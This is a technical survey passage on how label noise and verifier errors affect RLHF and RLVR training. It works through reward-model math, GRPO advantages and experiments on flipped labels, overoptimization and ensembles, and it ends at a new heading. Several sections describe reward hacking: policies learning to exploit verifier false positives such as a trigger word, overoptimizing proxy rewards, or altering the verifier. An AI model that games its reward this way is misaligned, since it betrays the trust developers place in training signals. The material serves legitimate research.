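# Robustness of RLHF to label noise and reward-model errors: experiments with rule-based and learned rewards

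## Rewards, labels and the errors they carry

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of their responses. Developers apply it after pretraining, when a model learns to predict text, to make the model a more useful assistant. A related method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), replaces those judgements with an automatic check of correctness, mainly for mathematics and programming. In both methods, the model being trained, called the policy, writes a response, receives a number called the reward, and becomes more likely to write the kinds of responses that received higher rewards.

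The reward is sometimes wrong. Annotators make mistakes or disagree, answer keys contain errors, and a checking program may reject a correct answer because of how the policy wrote it. Research on robustness examines how many such errors training can tolerate before the finished model gets worse, and which kinds do the most harm.

### From comparisons to a trained policy

Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the basic RLHF pipeline in three steps. First, developers start with a model that can already follow instructions. Second, they show annotators two responses to the same prompt, record which one each annotator prefers, and train a reward model on many of these preference labels. The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single score. Third, the policy writes responses to new prompts, the reward model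 scores each response as a whole, and a reinforcement learning algorithm uses the scores to adjust the policy.

The Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons, connects labels to scores. If the reward model gives responses A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted probability that an annotator prefers A is

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

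The probability that an annotator prefers A depends only on the gap between the two scores. A gap of zero means even odds, and a gap of 2 in favour of A means a probability of about 0.88. Developers fit the reward model by minimising a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the annotators' choices. With a gap of 2 in favour of A, the loss is 0.13 for a label that agrees and 2.13 for a reversed label, so a wrong label can strongly shift the pair's scores during training.

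A small calculation shows how random label errors affect this fit. Suppose annotators would choose A over B nine times in ten, and an experimenter reverses each label with probability 0.2, the flip rate. The recorded label then favours A with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. With unlimited labels for this one pair, the best-fitting gap shrinks from about 2.2 to about 1.0, but the order reverses only at flip rates above one half. Real reward models are rarely trained on the same pair twice and must generalise across pairs, so the calculation illustrates the mechanism but does not predict the size of the effect in practice.

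During the final step the policy does not simply chase the score. The usual objective is

expected reward − β × KL(policy, starting model),

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the model it started as, and β sets the price of moving. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, give two reasons for the penalty: it preserves variety in the responses, and it keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. The reward model is only a proxy for what people want. Training that goes on raising the proxy reward while true quality stalls or falls is known as overoptimization.

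### Replacing the reward model with a verifier

*Tulu 3* (2024), the technical report on an open family of language models, introduced the name RLVR. The method keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model with a verification function, which gives a fixed reward to a response that passes and zero to any other. For a mathematics problem, the function extracts the final answer and compares it with a reference answer. For a programming problem, it runs the code against unit tests, which check the output for given inputs. Lambert treats RLVR as the newest component of post-training, alongside instruction tuning and preference tuning, so a single model may well go through both RLHF and RLVR.

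A verifier can be a program, such as a string comparison, or a language model that judges whether a response is correct. A program computes a rule-based reward, while a model-based reward comes from a learned reward model or a language model acting as judge. The distinction between rule-based and model-based rewards is therefore not the same as the distinction between RLVR and RLHF. The scale of the reward also matters, because verifiers in RLVR usually return 0 or 1, while a preference-trained reward model returns a score with no natural cutoff between right and wrong.

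Whether a verifier has made an error also depends on what counts as correct. Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of verifier errors, that using final-answer correctness as the standard is a choice. If the designer cares about valid reasoning, the verifier makes an error when it rewards a right answer reached through faulty steps.

### How a reward becomes an update

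The two training algorithms that recur in this literature, proximal policy optimization (PPO) and group relative policy optimization (GRPO), convert the reward into an advantage, which measures how much better a response scored than expected. A positive advantage makes the response more probable and a negative one makes it less probable, with the size of the advantage determining how strongly. Both algorithms also limit how much a batch of responses can change the policy.

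They differ in where the expectation comes from. PPO trains a value model alongside the policy to predict the reward still to come. If the value model predicts 0.25 and the response earns 1, the advantage is 0.75, leaving aside refinements that spread it over the individual tokens. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, objected that the value model is typically about as large as the policy and costs a great deal of memory, and that a reward which arrives only at the last token makes accurate predictions at every earlier token hard to learn. GRPO drops the value model. It samples a group of G responses to the same prompt and compares each with its group:

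A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G),

where r_i is the reward of response i and std is the standard deviation of the rewards in the group.

If two of eight responses are correct and the verifier is perfect, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct response gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If the verifier mistakenly rewards one of the wrong responses, the mean rises to 0.375, the three rewarded responses get 1.29 each, and the remaining five get −0.77 each. The mistake promotes a wrong answer and weakens the push towards the right ones. On a harder problem, where all eight responses are wrong, a single mistaken reward produces an advantage of 2.65, the largest possible in a group of eight with rewards of 0 and 1. Without the mistake, that group would have had no effect, because equal rewards make every advantage zero.

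This arithmetic explains why experimenters distinguish two ways of flipping rewards, which can disturb GRPO differently at the same flip rate. A group-level flip reverses the rewards of all responses to a prompt together. Every advantage changes sign if the group is mixed, but if the rewards are all equal, the advantages stay at zero, because eight zeros just become eight ones. A response-level flip reverses each reward independently, so it can create differences between rewards that were equal.

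### Where errors enter

Errors reach the policy by way of the preference label, the reference answer, or the output of the reward function itself.

Preference labels are misleading when an annotator picks the worse response or when the two responses are about equally good. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a user asks for help with an outdoor running routine, and both responses only ask what kind of running or programme the user has in mind. The annotator must still pick one, and the label records that choice as a real difference in quality. The labels affect the policy only through the reward model, which is trained on very many of them, so isolated errors tend to average out but a bias that annotators share does not.

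A wrong reference answer is tied to a prompt, so the error recurs each time training returns to that prompt. If the key gives 12 where the true answer is 15, every correct response fails and only responses that arrive at 12 earn a reward. A group-level flip, in which an experimenter reverses the rewards of the whole group, has a different effect because it would also reward a response that ends in 13, which earns nothing under the wrong key.

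The reward output can be wrong even when every label and every reference is right. Gupta and Joshi distinguish several causes. The program may extract the wrong part of the response as its final answer. The checker may not treat "1/2" and "0.5" as equal, or the unit tests may omit the case in which the code breaks. In some set-ups the policy has enough access to alter the verifier or its surroundings. A learned reward model can also be wrong because it has to score responses unlike any in its training data.

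In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) observe that noise in the labels turns into noise in the reward. Even so, a noise percentage means little unless we know where the experimenter applied it. "Ten per cent noise" may refer to one preference label in ten, one answer key in ten or one reward in ten.

### Error rates and J

When rewards are 0 or 1, a verifier's false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong responses it rewards, and its false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of correct responses it rejects.

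Call the reward that a perfect verifier would give the true reward, and the reward that the policy actually receives the observed reward. If the response is wrong, the true reward is 0 and the observed reward is 1 with probability FPR, so its expected value is FPR. If the response is correct, the true reward is 1 and the observed reward is 1 unless the verifier rejects it, so its expected value is 1 − FNR. The step from the wrong response to the correct one is (1 − FNR) − FPR. A single line covers both cases:

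E[observed reward | true reward] = FPR + J × true reward, with J = 1 − FPR − FNR.

J is Youden's index. At J = 1, the verifier is perfect. At J = 0, it rewards correct and wrong responses equally often, so its rewards carry no information about correctness. Below zero, it rewards wrong responses more often than correct ones.

With a false positive rate of 0.1 and a false negative rate of 0.3, a correct response has an expected reward of 0.7 and a wrong one 0.1. The gap, J, is 0.6, compared with 1 for a perfect verifier. The false positive rate adds the same 0.1 to every expected reward, and subtracting the average removes it. If half of the responses to a prompt are correct, the expected average is 0.4, so correct responses are 0.3 above it and wrong ones 0.3 below. With a perfect verifier, both distances would be 0.5. Random errors of this size therefore shrink the signal to 60% of its full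 size without changing its direction. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which rescales the signal again, and Rad and colleagues use both effects to derive how the speed of learning depends on J.

When an experimenter flips each reward with the same probability f, both error rates equal f and J is 1 − 2f. J is therefore 0.2 at a flip rate of 0.4 and 0 at a flip rate of 0.5.

J does not determine what share of rewarded responses are correct, because that also depends on the policy. With the FPR still at 0.1 and the FNR at 0.3, a policy that solves one problem in ten is rewarded for 7 correct and 9 wrong responses out of 100, so more than half of the rewards go to mistakes. Once the policy solves nine problems in ten, the same verifier, with the same J, rewards 63 correct responses and 1 wrong one.

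The formula rests on two assumptions, which Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) state in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*. The two error rates must not vary with the prompt or the response, and, given whether a response is correct, the verifier's errors must be independent of the randomness in the policy's sampling. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that real verifiers can violate both assumptions, for instance when a stock phrase makes a wrong answer more likely to pass. FPR and FNR are then averages over the responses the policy is producing at the time.

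### Random, systematic and exploitable errors

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, distinguish random errors from non-random ones, and much of the later argument depends on this distinction. An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the response is correct, and not on anything else about the prompt or the response. For example, a tired teacher who occasionally ticks the wrong box makes random errors, and pupils can't alter the error rates by changing their work.

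A systematic error depends on a property of the prompt or the response. For example, an optical reader that cannot detect pencil marks gives zero to every correct sheet filled in with pencil. If pupils switch to pen, the false-negative rate falls even though the reader is unchanged. A policy can similarly learn to avoid a rejected format.

Systematic false positives lead to the opposite adjustment. If a teacher gives full marks to any essay longer than five pages, pupils who notice will write long essays, whether or not they are good. Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive exploitable when the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what the policy already writes at least occasionally. The definition also excludes systematic errors from which the policy can learn nothing. For example, if a programming problem's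 unit tests check nothing, every response passes, and GRPO makes no update when all the rewards in a group are equal.

An error rate measured before training is a poor guide to the rate during training if the policy can exploit the errors. For example, a verifier might be perfect except that it accepts any response containing the word "clearly". If the policy initially uses that word in 1% of its wrong responses, the FPR is 0.01 and J is 0.99. If the policy learns to use it in every response, the FPR rises to 1 and J falls to 0, even though the verifier has not changed.

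### The common design of the experiments

In most of the experiments, researchers take a reward they trust, called the gold reward, and make a worse version of it, called the proxy reward. They may reverse labels or rewards at a chosen flip rate, build a trigger into the verifier, or train several reward models of different accuracy. They then train one policy on each proxy, usually train another on clean rewards for comparison, and score all of them against the gold reward. Egashira and colleagues, for example, use sums of decimal numbers, which a program can mark without error. During training, they record the average reward from the corrupted verifier, which the policy optimises, and the average reward from the perfect one, which the policy never receives. When the two averages diverge, the policy is learning the corrupted verifier's mistakes.

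The plan requires a gold reward that is practical to compute, which limits where researchers can apply it. Arithmetic and short mathematical answers meet this requirement easily. In open-ended dialogue, no program can determine which response is better, so a larger reward model, a strong language model or a panel of people has to substitute for the true reward, and each of these makes errors.

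## Flipping preference labels before training a reward model

An experimenter can easily corrupt preference labels on purpose. For a flip rate of 30%, they swap the preferred and rejected responses in each comparison with probability 0.3, then train the reward model on the result. They draw the swaps only once, so the same labels stay flipped even if training passes over the data several times. The swaps affect the policy only through the trained reward model's scores.

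### Simulated teachers

Researchers had earlier simulated label errors in robotics, where a simulator can compute the true reward of any behaviour. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) introduced a benchmark in which a program replaces the human teacher. The program compares two short clips of a simulated robot learning to walk, press a button or sweep an object into place. The benchmark has six such teachers, one with perfect judgement and five that each depart from it in one way.

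| Teacher | How it labels a pair of clips |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Prefers the clip with the higher total true reward |
| Stochastic | Chooses at random with Bradley-Terry probabilities, so close pairs come out reversed more often |
| Mistake | Chooses like the oracle, then flips the label with probability 0.1 |
| Skip | Discards the pair if neither clip reaches a minimum reward |
| Equal | Records a tie if the two totals are close |
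| Myopic | Gives more weight to the end of the clip, discounting by 0.9 per step |

Lee and colleagues trained robots with two algorithms, ten runs each, and scored each robot by its true reward as a fraction of what ordinary training on that reward achieves. Both algorithms did fairly well with the oracle, skip and equal teachers, whose labels are never wrong. They often did poorly with the mistake and stochastic teachers, although the mistake teacher flips only one label in ten. On the four-legged walking task, robots trained with ties or skipped pairs did better than those trained on the oracle's forced choices. Label smoothing, a common remedy that trains on slightly softened labels, did not help with wrong labels.

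Of B-Pref's simulated annotator behaviors, only the uniform flip and the stochastic choice carry over well to language. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) points out that people do not usually judge a text by its last part, and that text annotation usually allows neither skips nor ties. It also notes that B-Pref imitates only human annotators, while AI systems now supply many of the labels for language models.

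The training procedure differs too. In B-Pref, the robot repeatedly acts, the teacher labels new clips, and the reward model trains on them. One of the two algorithms also rescores all the robot's past experience after every update. Later labels can therefore correct errors the reward model learned from earlier ones. The basic RLHF pipeline for language models doesn't allow this correction because it collects its labels first and then freezes the reward model.

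### One flipped pair, from label to policy

Suppose summary A of a news article is accurate, while summary B adds a date that isn't in the article. The annotator prefers A, and the experimenter flips the label to B.

Each training step on the Bradley-Terry loss pushes the gap between the reward model's two scores towards the recorded choice with a strength of 1 − P, where P is the probability the model already gives that choice. If the model correctly scores A two points above B, a correct label widens the gap with strength 0.12, and a flipped label narrows it with strength 0.88. The flipped label therefore has about seven times the effect, because the model was already confident in the correct choice.

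When a kind of pair appears very often in the data, random flips at a rate below one half shrink the reward gap between the two responses without reversing their order, as the earlier calculation for a single pair showed. If all annotators agree, the updates from correct and flipped labels balance when the reward model gives the truly better response a probability of 1 − f of being preferred, where f is the flip rate. The gap is 2.2 at a flip rate of 10%, 1.1 at 25% and 0.4 at 40%, whereas with clean labels it keeps growing until training stops.

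Random flips can do more harm when a kind of pair is rare. A reward model uses the same weights to score every response, so training on the flipped label also raises the scores of other responses that share whatever sets B apart from A, in this case an invented date. How much of this effect remains after training depends on how many other pairs show the same contrast. At a flip rate of 25%, if only five pairs contain an invented date, the wrong labels outnumber the right ones about one time in ten. With twenty-five such pairs, this happens about one time in 300. A model trained on a data set with thousands of rare contrasts will therefore learn some wrong preferences, even though every flip was random.

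Once training ends, the lesson is fixed. Say that the finished reward model gives 0.5 points too many to any summary with an invented date, and that the policy initially writes such a summary once in a hundred attempts. Every one of them receives the same undeserved 0.5. Under the usual KL penalty with weight β, the best possible policy has a known form:

new probability of a response ∝ old probability × exp(score / β).

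When β is 0.1, the extra 0.5 multiplies the odds of an invented date by exp(5), or about 148. If the summaries are otherwise equally good, the share with an invented date rises from 1% to 60%. When β is 1, it rises only to 1.6%. If the reward model had instead added a fresh random error with an average of zero to each response's score, the expected scores would not change, and the share would stay at 1%.

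When a reward model learns a randomly flipped label, the error becomes systematic. If the policy can produce responses that trigger the error, it becomes an exploitable false positive. The main difference from flipping the rewards of individual responses during policy training is that those flips are drawn independently for each response, so the errors can average out over the run.

### What noisy comparisons cost the policy

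Gao, Alon and Metzler measured how a policy's quality falls as the share of wrong labels rises. Their tasks were summarising Reddit posts and replying helpfully in a dialogue. For each task they trained an 11-billion-parameter model on human preference pairs and treated its scores as the gold reward. The policy, a 770-million-parameter model, wrote eight responses to each prompt, which they grouped at random into four pairs. The gold reward then determined the correct label for every pair, and one of three noise sources corrupted it:

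- Random noise flips each label with the same probability.
- Stochastic noise draws the label from a Bradley-Terry probability, so the two responses' gold scores matter and close pairs go wrong most often. A temperature setting controls the overall rate.
- Gaussian noise adds a normally distributed error to each gold score and prefers the response with the higher sum. It imitates an AI annotator whose own reward model is inexact.

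They tuned each source to produce between 5% and 50% wrong labels, in steps of five percentage points. They then measured the win rate, the share of new prompts on which the gold model scored the trained policy's response above the starting model's. A win rate of 50% means that training produced no improvement.

Below a noise rate of 30%, adding ten percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The win rate was still above one half on both tasks at 45% noise, but fell below one half at 50%, where labels carry no information, so training on pure noise did harm. The 30-point loss from ten points of noise reported in the abstract applies only to the upper end of the noise range.

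The number of labels needed to identify the majority preference may partly explain this shape. For a given certainty about which of two responses most labels favour, that number is roughly proportional to f(1 − f)/(1 − 2f)², where f is the flip rate. It about triples between flip rates of 20% and 30%, grows between four and five times from 30% to 40%, and has no limit as the rate approaches 50%. A data set with more labels than it needs can therefore tolerate the early increases, but it soon has too few as the flip rate rises further.

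At equal rates, the three kinds of noise did not differ significantly in the harm they caused, even though stochastic and Gaussian noise mostly reverse close pairs, where the worse response is nearly as good. They did differ when Gao, Alon and Metzler filtered the data, keeping only pairs whose gold scores were far enough apart that the Bradley-Terry formula put one response's probability of being preferred above some threshold. A threshold of 0.8 removed more than half of the pairs and still improved the policy consistently under stochastic and Gaussian noise. It did not help under random noise, because the flips were spread evenly and the remaining pairs had the same error rate as before. Very high thresholds hurt in every case because they left too few pairs.

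The filter has an advantage over any available in practice because it computes its confidence from the gold reward. A developer would have to estimate that confidence from a model trained on the noisy labels. Two forms of regularisation that don't require the gold reward did not repair the damage. A stronger KL penalty generally made no difference and sometimes hurt performance, while a higher dropout rate, which disables more of the network at random during training, clearly hurt it. Gao, Alon and Metzler kept the standard loss and did not test losses that correct for a known flip rate.

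Their experiment also differs from the RLHF pipeline in that it used direct preference optimization (DPO), which has no separate reward model. DPO uses β times the logarithm of how much more probable the policy has made a response as the reward score, and fits these scores to the labels with the same Bradley-Terry loss. A flipped label therefore affects the policy directly. The policy does not generate new responses and receive scores for them during training, so it cannot learn to exploit a reward model's mistakes. Gao, Alon and Metzler expected their findings to hold for PPO as well, because the objectives are essentially the same, but they had not tested this.

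### Accuracy and confidence of the noisy reward model

In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) trained reward models on flipped labels but did not train policies. They used four public data sets: HH-RLHF, dialogues from the AI company Anthropic; UltraFeedback, whose responses and rankings both come from models; LMSYS, votes from the Chatbot Arena website; and SafeRLHF, which concerns safety. They trained reward models on each data set from four base models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. The table shows each reward model's accuracy after 30% of labels were flipped, as a percentage of the best accuracy it reached.

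| Base model | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | LMSYS | SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 350 million | 88.6 | 95.0 | 94.9 | 92.6 |
| TinyLlama, 1 billion | 90.1 | 95.4 | 95.4 | 94.4 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 78.9 | 93.3 | 94.6 | 84.9 |
| Llama 2 Chat, 7 billion | 92.7 | 93.6 | 92.4 | 90.7 |

Shen and colleagues call all four data sets extremely noise-invariant and report little effect until 30% to 40% of labels are wrong. The percentages overstate robustness because random guessing gets half of the pairs right. A reward model with a clean accuracy of 70% would retain 71% of that accuracy by guessing. The lowest entry in the table, 78.9%, would then correspond to an accuracy of 55%, not far above chance, and the highest, 95.4%, to about 67%. Most of the table still shows robustness, but the Llama 2 result on HH-RLHF may not. Larger reward models were not more robust, as the plain 7-billion-parameter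 Llama 2 lost more than the two smaller models on every data set.

Flipping labels reduced the reward models' confidence more than their accuracy. Shen and colleagues examined the probability that each model gave to the better response on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models. These probabilities clustered around 0.5 as the flip rate rose. This is expected from the balance calculation above, because 30% random flips limit the ideal probability to 0.7 even when one response is unmistakably better. Accuracy can stay high while the margin shrinks because it depends only on which side of 0.5 a prediction falls.

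The probabilities also became better calibrated, matching more closely how often the model was right. On UltraFeedback, expected calibration error, the average distance between the two, fell from 0.183 without noise to 0.086 with 30% of labels flipped. This doesn't show that the reward model improved. Shen and colleagues observe that a useless predictor that always answers 0.5 has no calibration error on a balanced test set.

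A reward model that is uniformly less confident harms the policy less than one that ranks pairs in the wrong order. If noise halves every score gap, the optimum under the KL penalty is the same as if β had doubled, so a developer can compensate by halving β. GRPO removes the change of scale automatically because it divides by the spread of scores within each group. Neither adjustment corrects pairs that the reward model now ranks in the wrong order. A test on fixed pairs also cannot show how the model scores the responses a policy finds while optimising those scores. Measuring that requires training a policy and checking its responses against a gold reward.

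### Overoptimization without a single flipped label

Most of this work builds on the design in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Collecting human labels for every response from a changing policy is too expensive, so Gao et al. replaced the human with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they used 90,000 of these to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and tracked the proxy and gold scores as the policy moved away from its starting point.

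They optimised with PPO, mostly without an explicit KL penalty, and with best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-n sampling does not train the policy, and its distance from the starting policy is exactly KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold reward followed two simple formulas:

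- for best-of-n, R(d) = d × (α − β × d);
- for reinforcement learning, R(d) = d × (α − β × ln d).

The coefficients α and β depend on the proxy and differ between the two methods; this β is not the KL penalty coefficient. At small distances the α term dominates and the gold reward rises. At larger distances the β term dominates, and the gold reward falls while the proxy reward keeps rising. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). Gao, Schulman and Hilton chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed it at n = 60,000, so it correctly predicted results beyond the data used to choose it.

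The labels in these experiments had no noise, because the gold model always marked the response it scored higher as preferred. The proxies were wrong only because they were smaller than the gold model and were trained on a limited number of comparisons. Overoptimization can therefore occur without label noise, and an experiment that flips labels adds errors to a reward model that already has some.

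Gao, Schulman and Hilton also worked out how much damage evenly scattered errors can do. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. Selecting for a high proxy score then selects partly for high noise, and the expected gold gain is only a fraction of the proxy gain:

gold gain = proxy gain × Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise)).

If the two variances are equal, half of the apparent improvement is real. But in this model the gold reward never falls, however strong the selection. The fall in the experiments must therefore have another cause, which is thought to be mainly responses unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps. On this account, flips that spread small errors evenly over responses would waste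 optimisation effort, whereas flips that leave the proxy with a false rule could lower true quality once the policy follows that rule to responses unlike the training data.

With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxy reward models of every size were hardly better than chance. Above that number, more comparisons led to higher gold rewards and less overoptimization. Training for four passes over the same comparisons made no difference, but training for one pass over four times as many helped substantially. Repeating comparisons does not add independent evidence that could outweigh a wrong label.

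Collecting fresh labels during training may help more. Gao, Schulman and Hilton calculated the effect of retraining the reward model k times, each time after an equal share of the distance d. Under the simplifying assumption that α and β stay the same, the final gold reward rises by β × d × ln k. They did not test this experimentally, but it is a reason to prefer the B-Pref procedure, in which the reward model's mistakes do not stay fixed.

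### Adding 25% noise, and training five reward models

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the design with open models and added the label noise it had lacked. A 7-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold labels, and the policy had 1.4 billion parameters. In half of the comparison, they flipped the labels on 25% of the pairs to resemble the disagreement among human annotators. The proxy reward models were 60% to 75% accurate on validation pairs.

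Coste and colleagues' remedy was to train five reward models instead of one and to distrust responses on which the five disagreed. They trained all five on the same data, including the flipped labels, and varied only the order of the training pairs and the random starting values of the layer that outputs the score. They combined the five scores in three ways: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a penalty proportional to the variance.

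The method of combining scores can change which response ranks higher. Suppose the five models score one response 2, 2, 2, 2 and 7, and all score another 2.5. The first response has the higher mean, 3 to 2.5, but only because of one model's outlying score. The second ranks higher if the lowest score is used, 2.5 to 2. It also ranks higher under a variance penalty with a weight of 0.5, because the first response's variance of 4 reduces its score from 3 to 1, while the second's stays at 2.5.

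In best-of-n sampling with 44-million-parameter reward models, ensembles raised the final gold reward over the average single model by about 30% when labels were clean and by about 75% when a quarter were wrong. Each percentage compares an ensemble with a single model at the same noise level, so it doesn't measure how much the noise lowers the reward. With noisy labels, the simple mean still led to overoptimization, but the two conservative rules did not, up to n = 12,500, the largest value Coste and colleagues tried.

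Overoptimization was harder to prevent with PPO. Without a KL penalty, the conservative rules reduced it but did not eliminate it. Adding a small penalty of 0.01 eliminated it with no notable loss of performance. With a single reward model trained on noisy labels, preventing overoptimization required a penalty of 0.2, and the policy then improved much less.

Disagreement among the five models helps to explain these results. It was much higher from the start when the labels were noisy. As PPO optimised the mean, the variance of the scores grew about two and a half times, which suggests that the policy was moving towards responses that some of the models overrated. With the variance penalty, it grew by only about 20%. The five models had evidently learned different errors from the same flipped labels, so their disagreement could help identify overrated responses. It would not reveal an error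 that all five shared, so an ensemble trained on shared data is better protected against scattered flips than against a systematic bias in the labels.

Training five reward models also takes five times as much compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) tested an alternative that needs less compute, a single reward model with three output layers, on another family of models. With ordinary PPO, the gold reward again rose and then fell, and the model with three output layers mitigated this about as well as three full models did. The paper made this comparison for overoptimization in general, without adding label noise.

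### Noise and the amount of data in 2026

These experiments date from 2021 to 2024, and their language-model policies had at most 6 billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading systems. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) returned to the gold-reward-model design with newer and larger models, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They studied how the achievable gold reward depends on the number of comparisons, a relationship Gao, Schulman and Hilton could not describe cleanly.

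Their answer begins with a mathematical bound. If the gold rewards of possible responses are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, no method can gain more than

σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM))),

where K is the permitted KL divergence from the starting policy, M the number of comparisons, and p the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. Once K exceeds the logarithm of the data term, further optimisation cannot raise the limit and risks exploiting the proxy's errors. Tenfold increases in data, meanwhile, bring smaller and smaller improvements.

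The bound is the same for clean labels and for labels drawn at random with Bradley-Terry probabilities. Aouad and colleagues proved that a suitable choice of comparisons achieves growth of this order in both cases. With noisy labels, however, the guaranteed gain is smaller unless there are enough comparisons. Their construction is the most favourable case for correct labels to outvote flipped ones, because each response is compared with many others and its share of wins settles near the correct value as the comparisons accumulate.

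They drew noisy labels once and kept them fixed throughout training. Of 300,000 labels, 33.6% differed from the clean ones. They varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n sampling achieved with each reward model. The predicted curve, in which reward grows with the square root of ln M, fitted well with both clean and noisy labels, though less closely with noisy ones. For the smallest proxies, it explained 99.2% of the variation with clean labels and 95.1% with noisy labels, where a curve in ln M itself fitted slightly better. For the 1.7-billion-parameter proxies, the figures were 98.9% and 96.3%. They did not test the largest proxies with noisy labels.

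The result supports the older finding that a reward model can learn from data in which a third of the labels are wrong, and it adds a rule for how the benefit grows with more data. It does not establish that the noise did little harm, because the fit would still be good if noise had lowered the curve without changing its shape. The wrong labels also fell mostly on close pairs, unlike uniform flips, though Gao, Alon and Metzler had found the two about equally harmful at the same rate.

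The optimisation was also milder than in RLHF. Aouad and colleagues either picked the best of up to 8,192 responses from the starting model or reweighted those responses by their proxy scores. Both methods can use only what the starting model produced in that many attempts. PPO changes the policy step by step and can reach responses that the starting model would almost never write, where there are few comparisons to outweigh a mislabelled one. Aouad and colleagues say the next step is to test their law with policy training and real human preferences.

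## Flipped math rewards and reward models of graded accuracy

An experimenter can corrupt the reward directly during policy training instead of corrupting preference labels. Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, did this with math problems, where a program checks the answers. They then trained policies on open-ended questions using reward models with accuracies of 85%, 75% and 65%. The main policy in both halves of the paper is Qwen-2.5-7B, an open 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba.

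### Flipping all the rewards for a question

The experiments with rule-based rewards used 57,000 mathematics problems of varying difficulty. The policy generated four responses to each problem used in training. A program checked each final answer against the reference answer and gave a reward of 1 or 0. Lv and colleagues trained the policy using PPO without a KL penalty.

They varied the flip rate from 0% to 50% in steps of ten percentage points and flipped rewards at the group level, switching all four rewards for each randomly selected question. They argued that flipping each response independently would only make rewards sparser and slow training, but later experiments with code gave evidence against this view. Real answer checkers follow neither scheme, because they usually repeat the same mistake on the same answer.

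The policy was also unlikely to encounter the same flip twice. The published curves cover 150 steps with a batch size of 128, or at most 19,200 questions, about a third of the set. By contrast, errors in an answer key recur, and *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found measurable losses when only 20% to 30% of the data was noisy in this way.

The main test was MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Qwen-2.5-7B started at about 5% accuracy and peaked at 75.85% with clean rewards. With rewards flipped on 40% of questions, it peaked at 72.02%. At lower flip rates, it ended close to the clean result and got there about as quickly, but training failed at 50%.

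Results were similar but less steady on two harder tests, GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and the 2024 AIME (an American mathematics competition). The policy trained with 20% flips reached a higher peak on them than the one trained on clean rewards. This is weak evidence that noise helps, because the AIME has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points, and comparing peak scores favours whichever run fluctuates most.

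The smaller Qwen-2.5-3B also withstood a 40% flip rate but learned more slowly. Llama-3.1-8B performed much worse than the Qwen models even with clean rewards, and its MATH-500 accuracy fell to 0 at a 30% flip rate.

### Why 50% is the boundary

At a flip rate of f, J is 1 − 2f. If the policy solves a question with probability p, an accurate value model predicts a reward of f + J × p. Subtracting this prediction from the reward leaves the following average advantages:

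- correct response: J × (1 − p)
- wrong response: −J × p

Suppose that Qwen-2.5-7B initially solves 5% of its training problems, roughly its starting score on MATH-500. At a flip rate of 40%, 38% of all its responses are wrong and rewarded, and only 3% are correct and rewarded. Training still favours correct responses because they earn 0.60 on average, while wrong ones earn 0.40. The value model predicts the overall average of 0.41, so the average advantage is +0.19 for a correct response and −0.01 for a wrong one.

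At a flip rate of 50%, J is zero, so both average advantages are also zero and training has no consistent direction. Rad and colleagues derive the same boundary for GRPO. Gupta and Joshi accordingly describe the outcome at 50% as a failure to learn, although Lv and colleagues call it a collapse.

These averages help only if training includes enough questions. With a 40% flip rate, flipped questions outnumber the others in fewer than 1% of 128-question batches. Almost every training step therefore reinforces a habit that helps with nearly every problem, such as stating the final answer in the required format. A technique needed for only a few problems has far fewer correct rewards to outweigh the flipped ones.

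J does not explain why Llama failed at a 30% flip rate. J is 0.4 at that rate, twice the value at which Qwen still learned, so Llama should have learned more slowly but not ended with an accuracy of zero. The tolerable flip rate must also depend on the policy.

### A reward for phrases alone

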